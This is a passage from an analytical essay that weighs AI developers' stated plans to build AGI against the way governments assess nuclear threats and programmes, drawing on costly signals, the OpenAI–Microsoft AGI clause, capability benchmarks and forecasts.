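| Alibaba | September 2025 | Reach superintelligence by way of AGI | Mainly presented as an opportunity |
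| Anthropic | 2026 | Build ever more capable models, and bring "powerful AI" about safely | AI takeover, mass-casualty attacks, seizure of power, economic disruption |

AI developers differ more in the dangers they describe than in what they aim to build. In February 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also trying to build AI that surpasses people, put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20 per cent, according to Pillay (2025), in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*. That same month Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, suggested that the biggest risk might be missing out. So only some developers say that what they intend to build could be catastrophic.

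### Acts that a bluffer would avoid

Because people can easily state intentions they don't have, economists and political scientists look for costly signals, which are acts that are worthwhile for someone who is sincere but too burdensome for someone who is bluffing. The political scientist James Fearon described two kinds in 1997. A government can take on a burden immediately, for example by mobilising troops, or it can make backing down harmful to itself, for example by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

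A little algebra shows when such an act is informative. Let B be what a company gains from being believed, and C the cost of the act after subtracting whatever the company would earn back in its ordinary business. Let V be the extra value of the act to a company that really is pursuing AGI. A bluffer will act only if B is greater than C. A sincere company will act if B + V is greater than C. The act therefore distinguishes them only when

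B < C < B + V

Suppose a company would gain $20 billion from being believed when it says it intends to build AGI, and its data centres would cost $50 billion. If ordinary AI services would earn back $40 billion, the net cost is $10 billion, and even a bluffer would build the data centres. If the services would earn back only $20 billion, the net cost is $30 billion. A bluffer would not build them, but a sincere company would if pursuing AGI were worth more than another $10 billion to it.

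AI developers are spending heavily. Pillay wrote that companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars during 2025 to scale up AI systems in pursuit of superhuman capabilities. That October, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. Meta expected total expenses of $114 billion to $118 billion for the year, including those unrelated to AI, according to Madhyamam. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years for AI and cloud computing. OpenAI was also losing money, and TIME reported in January 2025 that it had projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 and no profit until 2029.

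Spending on computing power is weaker evidence about AGI than its size suggests, because the same computers also run products that people pay for. In September 2025 Altman wrote that he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. In the same post he called more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue". A company with no interest in AGI that expected huge demand for chatbots might build much the same thing. Most of the money also comes from investors and lenders, so the spending partly reflects what they believe.

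Safe Superintelligence is a clearer case because it has no ordinary business. Komo's *What is Safe Superintelligence?*, an online directory entry, puts its valuation at $32 billion in April 2025, with about 50 staff, no product and no revenue. The valuation shows only that investors were persuaded. But Sutskever, its co-founder, refused when Meta tried to buy the company that year. If he had been bluffing, this was a good chance to take the money and leave, though he might have been holding out for a better price.

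OpenAI's dated targets are a signal of Fearon's second kind, since missing them in public would be embarrassing. The company also seems to have reorganised itself around them. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review report that OpenAI had redirected its entire research operation towards the automated researcher. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its researchers were running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour, and that the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. The ratio is good evidence of effort, although, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it measures how much work people hand to agents and not how many researchers the agents could replace.

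The targets would be stronger evidence if someone outside OpenAI had judged whether they were met. OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and measured the result itself, so it ran little risk of having to announce that it had failed. It acknowledged that its measurements were preliminary, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

### The contract that turned on AGI

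For several years, a large amount of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft would have rights only to OpenAI's technology from before AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from then on. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter was too loose to settle a commercial dispute. A later, unpublished agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for its early investors. According to TIME, OpenAI's board still had "reasonable discretion" to decide whether this had happened.

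The clause is not a costly signal from OpenAI, because if AGI arrived, Microsoft would lose access to the technology and OpenAI would be free of a partner. Siegler, who writes about the technology industry, describes the clause as giving OpenAI power over Microsoft, and Fortune (2025) repeated reports that Microsoft feared a premature declaration of AGI. OpenAI would gladly have signed such a clause even if it were bluffing about AGI. If the clause is evidence of anyone's belief, it suggests that Microsoft did not think AGI was close, since it invested more than $13 billion on terms that would otherwise have been poor.

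The companies later weakened the clause and then removed it. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel had done so. Under an amendment published in April 2026, the payments instead run until 2030 regardless of technological progress (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI gave up a way to end the payments early, which a company expecting AGI before 2030 would have reason to keep. But it also obtained a cap on the payments and the right to sell its products through any cloud provider, so the deal could have made sense even if OpenAI expected AGI soon.

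### Warnings and the marketing explanation

A company that only wanted to sell a product would not normally call it a threat to human life. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Developers have also asked for rules. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei wants limited rules now and more evidence before stronger ones are adopted.

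Sceptics reply that such warnings harm developers less than they seem to, or even benefit them. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's Brain research team, suggested in 2023 that large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction because the resulting rules would burden their open-source competitors. The rules developers request are also mostly ones they could easily follow. OpenAI already publishes figures on its progress, so a duty to publish them would hardly hurt it.

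Other critics focus more on the promises than on the warnings. In early 2025, VentureBeat (2025) called Altman's claims about AGI and superintelligence "massive hype". Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, said *The Gentle Singularity* promoted AGI and suggested that OpenAI was close to it, while playing down what its arrival would mean. *Meta*, by the market research company Forrester, linked Zuckerberg's turn to superintelligence to Meta's need for a new source of growth. Zuckerberg had renamed the company in 2021 after the metaverse, a virtual world that most people never joined. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, found his pitch underwhelming compared with the money he was spending.

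OpenAI's shifting definitions of AGI support the sceptics. Its Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and the company's contract with Microsoft used an amount of profit. When OpenAI drew up a scale of AI progress in 2024, Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on it. In February 2025 Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and added a footnote saying that his use of the term did not change its meaning in the Microsoft contract. A company with this much freedom to define AGI can announce that it has succeeded, or postpone the announcement, when that suits its business.

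Other evidence counts against the marketing explanation. Fortune (2025) reported that teasers posted by OpenAI staff in January 2025 helped start rumours that the company had secretly reached AGI, and that Altman then told people to lower their expectations. Someone interested only in sales might have let the rumours spread. Companies also do not seem to need warnings of extinction to sell AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up, and his company has sold a great deal of AI.

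David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that the claim that talk of extinction is a publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", according to openparliament.ca. He said the concern is decades old and he had worked in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He acknowledged that the chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thought they were mostly frightened of what they were a few years from building. He thought they wanted somebody to stop the race, although they generally did not believe anybody could.

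The concern is older than the companies, so they did not invent it. The best evidence that the founders themselves held it early is what they wrote before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011. In 2016, five years before Anthropic began, Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should get there first. Private documents, such as the captured Iraqi records, are usually better evidence than speeches, but this email is imperfect evidence because Musk shared the fear and was a likely source of money.

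The founders may have sincerely held their early beliefs about AGI and later also used them to raise funds. Altman's tone has changed, and in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he expected superintelligence to be "hugely positive" for the world. These mixed motives matter less to a government than they might seem to, because the first of the five premises requires only that the developer intends to build AGI, even if the motive is money.

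### Trying, succeeding by a date, and accepting the risk

A developer that says "We are building AGI" may be committing to try, to succeed by some date, or to go ahead despite the danger. The evidence is much better for some of these commitments than for others.

The evidence that the leading AI developers are trying to build AGI is about as strong as evidence of intent can be. They have hired for it, reorganised their research around it and spent money on it that they could have used elsewhere, and no serious critic says they are secretly doing something else. The main doubt is about companies such as Meta, which may be using "superintelligence" as a name for a range of profitable products.

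The dates AI developers predict deserve much less trust, even when the developers are sincere. In 2021, for example, Altman put $375 million into Helion, a company that wants to generate electricity by nuclear fusion, which is a costly signal. In July 2022 he wrote that Helion was on pace to show in 2024 that it could get more energy out of fusion than it put in. Helion did not show this in 2024. Altman plainly meant what he said about fusion, but he was wrong about when. AI leaders also disagree widely about dates. Early in 2026 Amodei thought there was a decent chance of powerful AI within one or two years. Lockwood, who collects such predictions, lists Hassabis as expecting AGI to begin emerging between 2030 and 2035, and the head of the Chinese company Baidu as putting it more than ten years away. To judge whether any of them is right, a government needs evidence about capability, which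 their sincerity doesn't provide.

It is hardest to say whether developers have accepted the risk. Officially they have not. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and promised to slow or stop if it found the risk unacceptable. Its chief futurist, Josh Achiam, said at an OpenAI Forum event that society should help decide democratically how much risk is acceptable. If these promises are sincere, OpenAI intends to build AGI only if it can do so safely, which makes its declaration conditional, rather like the Saudi prince's.

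But the conditions are vague, and the developer judges whether it has met them. Under the Charter, a typical reason for OpenAI to step aside is that a rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Amodei's estimate for powerful AI is close to that, yet OpenAI still competes hard with Anthropic. It can always answer that the odds are too low or that Anthropic is not careful enough. In 2024, OpenAI also disbanded its team for controlling superintelligent systems, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Helen Toner, who was on the board that briefly dismissed Altman in 2023, told Pillay that AI teams had cut corners several times to launch before a competitor.

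The race also gives developers a reason to build AGI even if they don't think it is safe. Amodei has said that building too fast risks losing control of AI, and that building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win. Krueger heard the same reasoning from people across the industry, who say that if they do not build it, somebody else will. A developer that thinks this way may consider the risk terrible and still take it, because it expects to handle the risk better than its rivals would. Outsiders should therefore not assume that developers who sincerely fear AGI will stop building it.

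### A benefit intended and a danger foreseen

A weapon programme aims to build something dangerous. Even if a government wants a bomb only to deter attack, the bomb must be able to destroy a city to do so. AI developers say they want cures, scientific discoveries and wealth, and human extinction would contribute nothing to any of these. They foresee catastrophe as a possible side effect of their work.

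Moral philosophers have long distinguished intended harm from harm that is only foreseen. Under the doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, causing a foreseen harm can be permissible if the harm is not the means to the good result and the good is large enough to justify it. Criminal law similarly tends to punish a person who consciously takes an unjustified risk less severely than one who sets out to kill, but it holds both responsible. The developers' warnings therefore count against them in one respect, because a company that has called its product a possible cause of extinction cannot later say that nobody could have known.

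Governments already license people who want a benefit and foresee a danger. Nobody suspects an electricity company of wanting a meltdown, so a nuclear regulator spends little time on the company's motives. The company has to apply before it builds and runs a plant. It must describe how an accident could happen, show what would prevent or contain it, and accept inspectors who can order it to shut down. The American regulator uses a benchmark of no more than about one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core will be seriously damaged. The company has to prove its case, and it can fail to do so without being accused of bad intentions.

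Licensing suits AI developers better than the policing of nuclear proliferators does, because the developers' purpose is public and the dispute is about whether they can control the result. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Pillay that the first safety standard should require companies to show how they will keep their models under control. That requirement is essentially a licence condition, and it would apply equally whether a developer was sincere, careless or exaggerating.

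The comparison is weak in several places. A reactor's designers know most of the ways it can fail, and they can calculate the odds from tests and decades of operation. Musk's 20 per cent chance of the end of humanity is a guess, and there is no agreed method for improving it. But no applicant who offered such a guess could expect to get a reactor licence. If a regulator applied ordinary licensing standards to superintelligence today, it would probably have to refuse. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, reaches the same conclusion with an argument that does not assume any developer means harm. Writing in Persuasion in June 2026, he took the companies' stated aim at face value, argued that nobody knows how to control what they want to build, and called for an international ban.

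A licence also comes from one government, which weighs the benefits and dangers for its own people. The worst reactor accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, spread contamination across Europe but did not threaten any other country's existence. Loss of control over a superintelligence might do so, and foreigners would bear that risk without having had any part in approving it, much as they do when a neighbouring country builds a bomb.

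Some of the intended benefits would also be dangerous to other people. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI, and he compares powerful AI to a country of geniuses that might be able to dominate the world militarily. A Chinese official who read this would recognise American superiority as one of his aims rather than a side effect. To the Chinese government, an American AI laboratory could look much like a weapons programme, even if everyone working there was focused on medicine.

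## Whether the builder could succeed

The second premise is that the developer could build AGI. No government has much practice in judging whether a company that promises to surpass human intelligence can do so, but the United States has spent more than fifty years assessing claims by private individuals to have a nuclear bomb.

### Anonymous bomb threats

In October 1970 the mayor of Orlando, Florida, found a letter on his windscreen. According to Reed's article for the American Physical Society, the writer claimed to have hidden a "nuclear fission device" in the city and demanded money ($1 million, according to Gizmodo) and safe passage out of the country. The science in the letter was garbled, but a second note included a drawing of the device that an expert considered roughly accurate. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, had no procedure for such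 a threat.

The police solved the case by ordinary detective work. The second note gave a return address, which turned out to be an abandoned house. Neighbours said a boy sometimes came to mow the lawn, and his handwriting matched the note. He was 14 and had no bomb. His drawing showed that he had some idea of what a bomb looked like, but not that he had any uranium, which is much harder to get.

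More hoaxes followed. In May 1974 an extortionist threatened to blow up Boston unless he received $200,000, and the response was badly organized. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), scientists and their equipment landed at different airports, and the team had no power drills for fitting radiation detectors into its rented vans. That November the Commission made its Nevada office responsible for nuclear bomb threats and for finding lost or stolen weapons. The office set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST). According to documents at the National Security Archive, NEST's members kept their ordinary jobs in weapons design and similar work.

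NEST could not afford to search every city that somebody named in a letter. In 1978 Fred Jessen of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, started a programme to decide which threats deserved a search. Reed says that its assessors consider three things:

- technical feasibility, or whether the thing described could work;
- operational practicality, or whether this person could obtain what the plan needs and carry it out;
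- behavioural resolve, or whether the person seems determined to go through with it.

Two teams check each other's conclusions before anyone advises the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does similar work, according to its *Threat Assessment* page, helping the FBI and the Energy Department judge whether people who offer to sell nuclear material really have any.

A threat can do well on one test and fail another. In 1975 somebody threatened to destroy New York unless paid $30 million, and enclosed a drawing by a person with evident knowledge of nuclear physics. The FBI left a fake ransom, but nobody collected it. In 1979 the manager of a nuclear plant in North Carolina found a letter and a vial outside his office. The writer claimed to have stolen more than 66 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and threatened to send samples to the press and to anti-nuclear groups unless he received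 $100,000. The plant confirmed that the uranium was missing. NEST scientists and an expert in the psychology of language concluded that the writer had no technical training and probably worked at the plant. The FBI soon arrested an employee, who told agents where to find the uranium. His threat was credible because he threatened only to send out samples of the uranium. If he had claimed to have made a bomb from it, the threat would have failed the technical test, because low-enriched uranium cannot make one.

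Reed counts about 350 nuclear extortion threats in the United States since 1970, virtually all of them hoaxes. When real threats are this rare, even a good assessment will flag mostly hoaxes. Suppose that one threat in 350 is real, and that assessors recognise 95 per cent of real threats but also wrongly flag 5 per cent of hoaxes. In every 350 threats, they would flag about 17 hoaxes and probably the one real threat, so a flagged threat would have only about a 5 per cent chance of being real. Even that chance may well be enough to justify sending out search vans.

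Assessors also cannot dismiss every extraordinary claim, because some prove accurate, as one did in a 1980 extortion case involving a conventional bomb. That August, men pretending to deliver a copying machine left a large metal box in a casino near Lake Tahoe. In a letter left with it, the bomb's builder demanded $3 million and warned that not even its creator could disarm it. Specialists evacuated the building and studied the box for more than 30 hours. When they tried to disarm it, they set off nearly half a ton of dynamite and wrecked much of the casino.

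When assessors do not know who the builder is, they have little operational evidence, and searching takes a great deal of effort. In October 2001 the CIA told President Bush that terrorists might have a nuclear weapon bound for New York. According to the Bulletin, the search lasted almost four years, covered more than 900 places and found no worrying readings. AI developers are easier to assess in this respect because they have addresses, employees, electricity bills and products that anyone can test.

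### The record of nuclear estimates

Governments have known much more about other states' nuclear programmes than about anonymous extortionists, and they have still made large mistakes. As the Second World War ended, American intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb project, predicted 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Navy expected a Soviet bomb in 1965, the Army in 1960 and the Air Force by 1952. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. By contrast, *Spying on the Nazi and Soviet Bombs* (McDonnell, 2020) recounts that American intelligence correctly judged during the war that the German project was far behind.

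Later errors seem mostly to have been overestimates. In *Misunderestimation* (2006), Montgomery and Mount compared American estimates with the real progress of 16 of the 25 states on their list, and found that the United States had overestimated programmes far more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. When Koch interviewed Alexander Montgomery for *Weapons grade* in 2010, the count was nine overestimates in 16 countries. Montgomery thought that existing policy had often distorted the analysis. He gave the example of North Korea, where American warnings about uranium enrichment had grown more ominous as relations worsened, and he doubted that the country had a developed enrichment programme. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant. Analysts might still have exaggerated its progress in 2002, but they were right to suspect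 it of pursuing enrichment, so new evidence can change how even past estimates are scored.

Alexander Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Cold War archives. Writing for Good Authority, he calculated that well over 90 per cent of British and American estimates were correct, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. Montgomery judged the estimates for each country as a whole, so one serious exaggeration could outweigh years of accurate reports. Bollfrass scored estimates individually, and many of them must have described programmes that were making little progress.

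His longer article, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, finds that American, British and West German agencies usually described a country's current nuclear capabilities accurately but did much worse at predicting what it would do next. That distinction is more useful here than either total. In October 1964 American analysts estimated that India could have about a dozen weapons by 1970, but India took about two decades longer to build an arsenal. In 1969 British intelligence said it could give six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground one. India exploded a device underground in May 1974, and neither Britain nor the United States gave any warning. The British had conceded that India could prepare a simple demonstration secretly and at short notice, which is roughly what happened.

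Analysts can learn from their errors if events reveal them. Miller's online appendix for *Learning to Predict Proliferation* scores American predictions about whether countries would seek nuclear weapons, which is a question about intentions. Predictions that a country would do so were right 44 per cent of the time in 1957 and 1958, and 84 per cent of the time between 1960 and 1966. Miller could score them because most of the estimates concerned a named country and a period of about ten years. He had to leave out about a fifth of the assessments because they used words such as "could" or "might", and many statements about AGI would also be too vague to score.

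The nuclear record also gives reason not to doubt a builder's ability just because it talks openly about its aims. Bollfrass notes that Pakistan and North Korea made little secret of wanting nuclear weapons, yet American intelligence still underestimated their ability to build them. WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea’s Nuclear Strides* reports that the agencies had accurately projected the general course of North Korea's programme for decades, but that its rapid advances in 2017 surprised them.

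### Why later bomb projects struggled

The political scientist Jacques Hymans found in *Botching the Bomb* (2012) that bombs had become harder to build, even as knowledge spread. All seven countries that began dedicated weapon projects before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began after 1970, only three had a bomb by 2012, after about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's result was still open.

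Hymans blames bad management. The early projects mostly gave scientists considerable professional independence. In many later ones, rulers set impossible deadlines, demanded personal loyalty and bullied the experts they depended on. Montgomery observed that Libya and Iraq both failed despite a lot of foreign help, and that the parts clandestine suppliers sold them were often poor.

Hymans's comparison does not isolate the effect of management, because the early group included the world's strongest industrial powers, while several later projects faced export controls, diplomatic pressure or bombing. Still, his counts are good evidence that a known design, money and a determined ruler are not enough to succeed. The leading AI companies resemble his early group more than his later one. They employ many of the field's best researchers, who can take much of their knowledge to a competitor if their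 employer treats them badly.

A government can also sincerely announce something it cannot do. In 1949 President Juan Perón of Argentina gave an Austrian scientist, Ronald Richter, a huge budget and a laboratory on a remote island. In March 1951 the two men announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the sun. They said he had done so without the materials that other countries thought indispensable. Scientists abroad were sceptical. Perón closed the project in September 1952, after Argentine physicists inspected it and found no fusion.

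Perón had met the behavioural test by spending a great deal of money and staking his reputation on the result. The project failed the technical test, and outsiders could tell quickly because they knew roughly how hot a gas must be for its nuclei to fuse. The sceptics were right about Richter's machine, but that did not justify dismissing fusion in general. The American physicist Lyman Spitzer did not believe the news, but it prompted him to think about how to confine such a hot gas, and he went on to found the fusion programme at Princeton.

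### A small start-up and a leading developer

Livermore's three tests work reasonably well for announcements of AGI. Consider an imaginary start-up with 12 employees and 500 rented Nvidia H100 chips, a common type for training AI models, that promises AGI within 18 months. Its founders may be completely sincere. Operationally, they are in trouble. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second, and in practice perhaps 40 per cent of that. In a year of about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the start-up would therefore have

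500 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is not AGI, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the start-up's rate, that much computation would take about 80 years.

The founders could answer that they have found a better method, and methods do improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, it would take about four years, or a little over six halvings, to cut Grok 4's requirement to one year of the start-up's supply, and the leading companies would benefit from most of the same improvements. The start-up could also begin by downloading a powerful model that another company has published. This would save it most of the initial training, an advantage that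 no bomb project has had. It would then still need a discovery that much richer competitors had missed. That is possible, and a government should look again if the start-up demonstrates something remarkable or suddenly rents a hundred times as many chips. Until then, its announcement is weak evidence that it will build AGI.

OpenAI, by contrast, has already built some of the most capable models in the world, and it has the staff, money and computing power to keep trying. Its main operational difficulty may be keeping its own systems under control. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, it paused training its latest models until it had better safeguards, so its schedule could slip even if its methods work. The technical test is harder to apply because nobody knows whether improving the present kind of model will lead to AGI. A government therefore has to judge from the progress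 so far.

### What the measurements show

The best-known measure of that progress comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

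METR could not say how much more, because its current tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Forecasters often extend the trend anyway. To get from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours, the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times. In METR's January table, it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and at that rate it would reach a month about ten months after the Mythos measurement. If it doubles every four months, which is closer to later readings by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, that would take 13 or 14 months. At the average rate since 2019, a doubling about every 196 days, it would take nearly two years.

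A model with a month-long horizon might still not be AGI. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and have results that a computer can score, whereas much paid work involves vague instructions, other people and success that is hard to define. A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard. If a project requires ten tasks to succeed at the first attempt, a model that succeeds half the time on each will complete about one project in a thousand, while one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time will complete about 60 per cent of them.

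Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks on one scale. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates the recent pace at 14 or 15 points a year, which is much faster than before 2024 but has been fairly steady since. The index therefore shows little sign that progress is stalling or, so far, that AI is improving itself at an ever faster rate. The scale is also arbitrary, and no particular score is known to mark AGI.

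AI developers have begun to measure how much of their own research AI does. This is closer to what governments need to know, because systems that could do all of it might improve very quickly. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's own software in May. In September, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The increase is too large to ignore. But the estimate comes from a company that benefits from it, as with OpenAI's research intern, whereas a second team would have checked it at Livermore.

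Outside evaluations are fewer and less favourable. In August 2025, METR judged GPT-5 unlikely to be able to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, one of the thresholds it uses for dangerous automation of research. Later models do far better on METR's tasks, so that judgement is now dated. More recently, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish how often this happens, but they are a reason to be cautious about treating counts of completed tasks or lines of code as evidence that AI can do research well.

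### A bomb that had exploded and a machine that nobody has built

After August 1945 nobody could reasonably argue that an atomic bomb was impossible. Within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government even published a general account of how it had organised the work. From then on, the main question about any other country was whether it could assemble the material, people and money. Outsiders could often turn part of that question into simple arithmetic. If Q is the amount of nuclear material a bomb needs, S the amount a state already has, and r the amount it can add each month, then the time it needs to obtain the rest is

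T = (Q − S) / r

A state that has a fifth of what it needs and adds 8 per cent of the total each month will have enough in ten months. The state may then take much longer to make a working weapon, and analysts may have the wrong value for S or r. But they know what they are trying to estimate, and new information about the state's equipment improves their estimate.

Nobody knows Q for AGI. In a 2020 report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate its range by comparing AI training with biology. Her lowest figure, about 10²⁴ FLOP, was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. Her highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, which is 10¹⁷ times as much. Companies have already used more than the lower amount without producing AGI, so either present methods are less efficient than a child's brain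 or computation is the wrong thing to measure.

A closer nuclear parallel is the period from 1939 to 1942, when physicists knew that a uranium nucleus could split but had not yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Good physicists disagreed about whether anyone could build a bomb in time to affect the war. Werner Heisenberg misjudged what was feasible despite his expertise. When he and other German nuclear scientists held by the British heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, he at first refused to believe it.

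The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible in a physical system. The sun proved the same about fusion, but Richter still could not achieve it on his island. Physicists could confidently dismiss his approach because they knew what temperature and density fusion required. AI researchers cannot yet calculate how far a given model is from AGI, so they can neither confidently dismiss an approach nor show that it will work.

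### Fast and slow forecasts

With no agreed end point, serious forecasters disagree by decades. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project are among those who expect the fastest progress. Their April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI surpassing the best programmers early in 2027 and superintelligence arriving by the end of that year. They have since moved their expected dates later, but they still consider very rapid progress likely. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 implies a similarly fast timeline, though a target is partly an attempt to make something happen.

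The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records ("superforecasters"), and their forecasts are far more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Together, the experts' figures imply very roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and update predictions, fall between these views.

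| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 scenario | AI better than the best programmers | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher (a target) | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

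The forecasts concern different events, so they disagree less than their dates suggest. The institute's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could automate most AI research and still fall short of that in, say, law or teaching. Definitions explain only part of the gap, however. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its panel may therefore be underestimating the pace, as Groves did with the Soviet bomb, or it may be right that benchmarks are a poor guide to performance in whole occupations.

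Some critics doubt that current methods will ever produce AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to lead AI research at Meta, told Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that systems trained mainly on text do not learn enough about how the physical world works to plan in it. If he is right, today's leading developers will not reach AGI by applying more computing power to their present methods. He still thinks human-level AI is possible and has started a company to pursue it another way, so his objection gives a government little reason to ignore the whole field.

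The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable on problems too different from their training. According to Expansión, he disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules a player has to discover, provide evidence both for and against his argument. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best model solved 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026, and that Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September, a very large gain on problems meant to be unfamiliar. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory, so the result depended heavily on the software used with the model. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

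When Gooen wrote in 2021, an official could reasonably have thought a plan to build AGI as unlikely to succeed as a plan to colonize Mars, but that view is much harder to justify now. At the start of 2025, AI models could complete software tasks that take a person an hour. They can now complete tasks that take at least two working days, and they have begun to do a measurable share of AI research. Even forecasters who expect slow progress think AGI is more likely than not this century. A government may still reasonably doubt that OpenAI will meet its 2028 target, since that would require a recent trend to continue into kinds of work that nobody has yet measured well. But it has much less reason to treat the company's chance of success as negligible, and it should expect its estimate to change within months as new results arrive.

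## Whether the result would be dangerous

Governments dealing with a suspected bomb programme rarely discuss whether a bomb would be dangerous, because the two dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed well over 100,000 people. Theorists have disputed what happens when another state gets one. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in 1981 that a slow spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely, because states that had them would be afraid to attack one another. His argument still depended on the bomb being as destructive as everybody thought.

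For AGI, this third premise is probably the most disputed of the five. Nobody has built AGI, so every claim about its effects is a prediction, and well-informed people predict anything from ordinary economic change to human extinction.

### Predictions about a bomb that nobody had built

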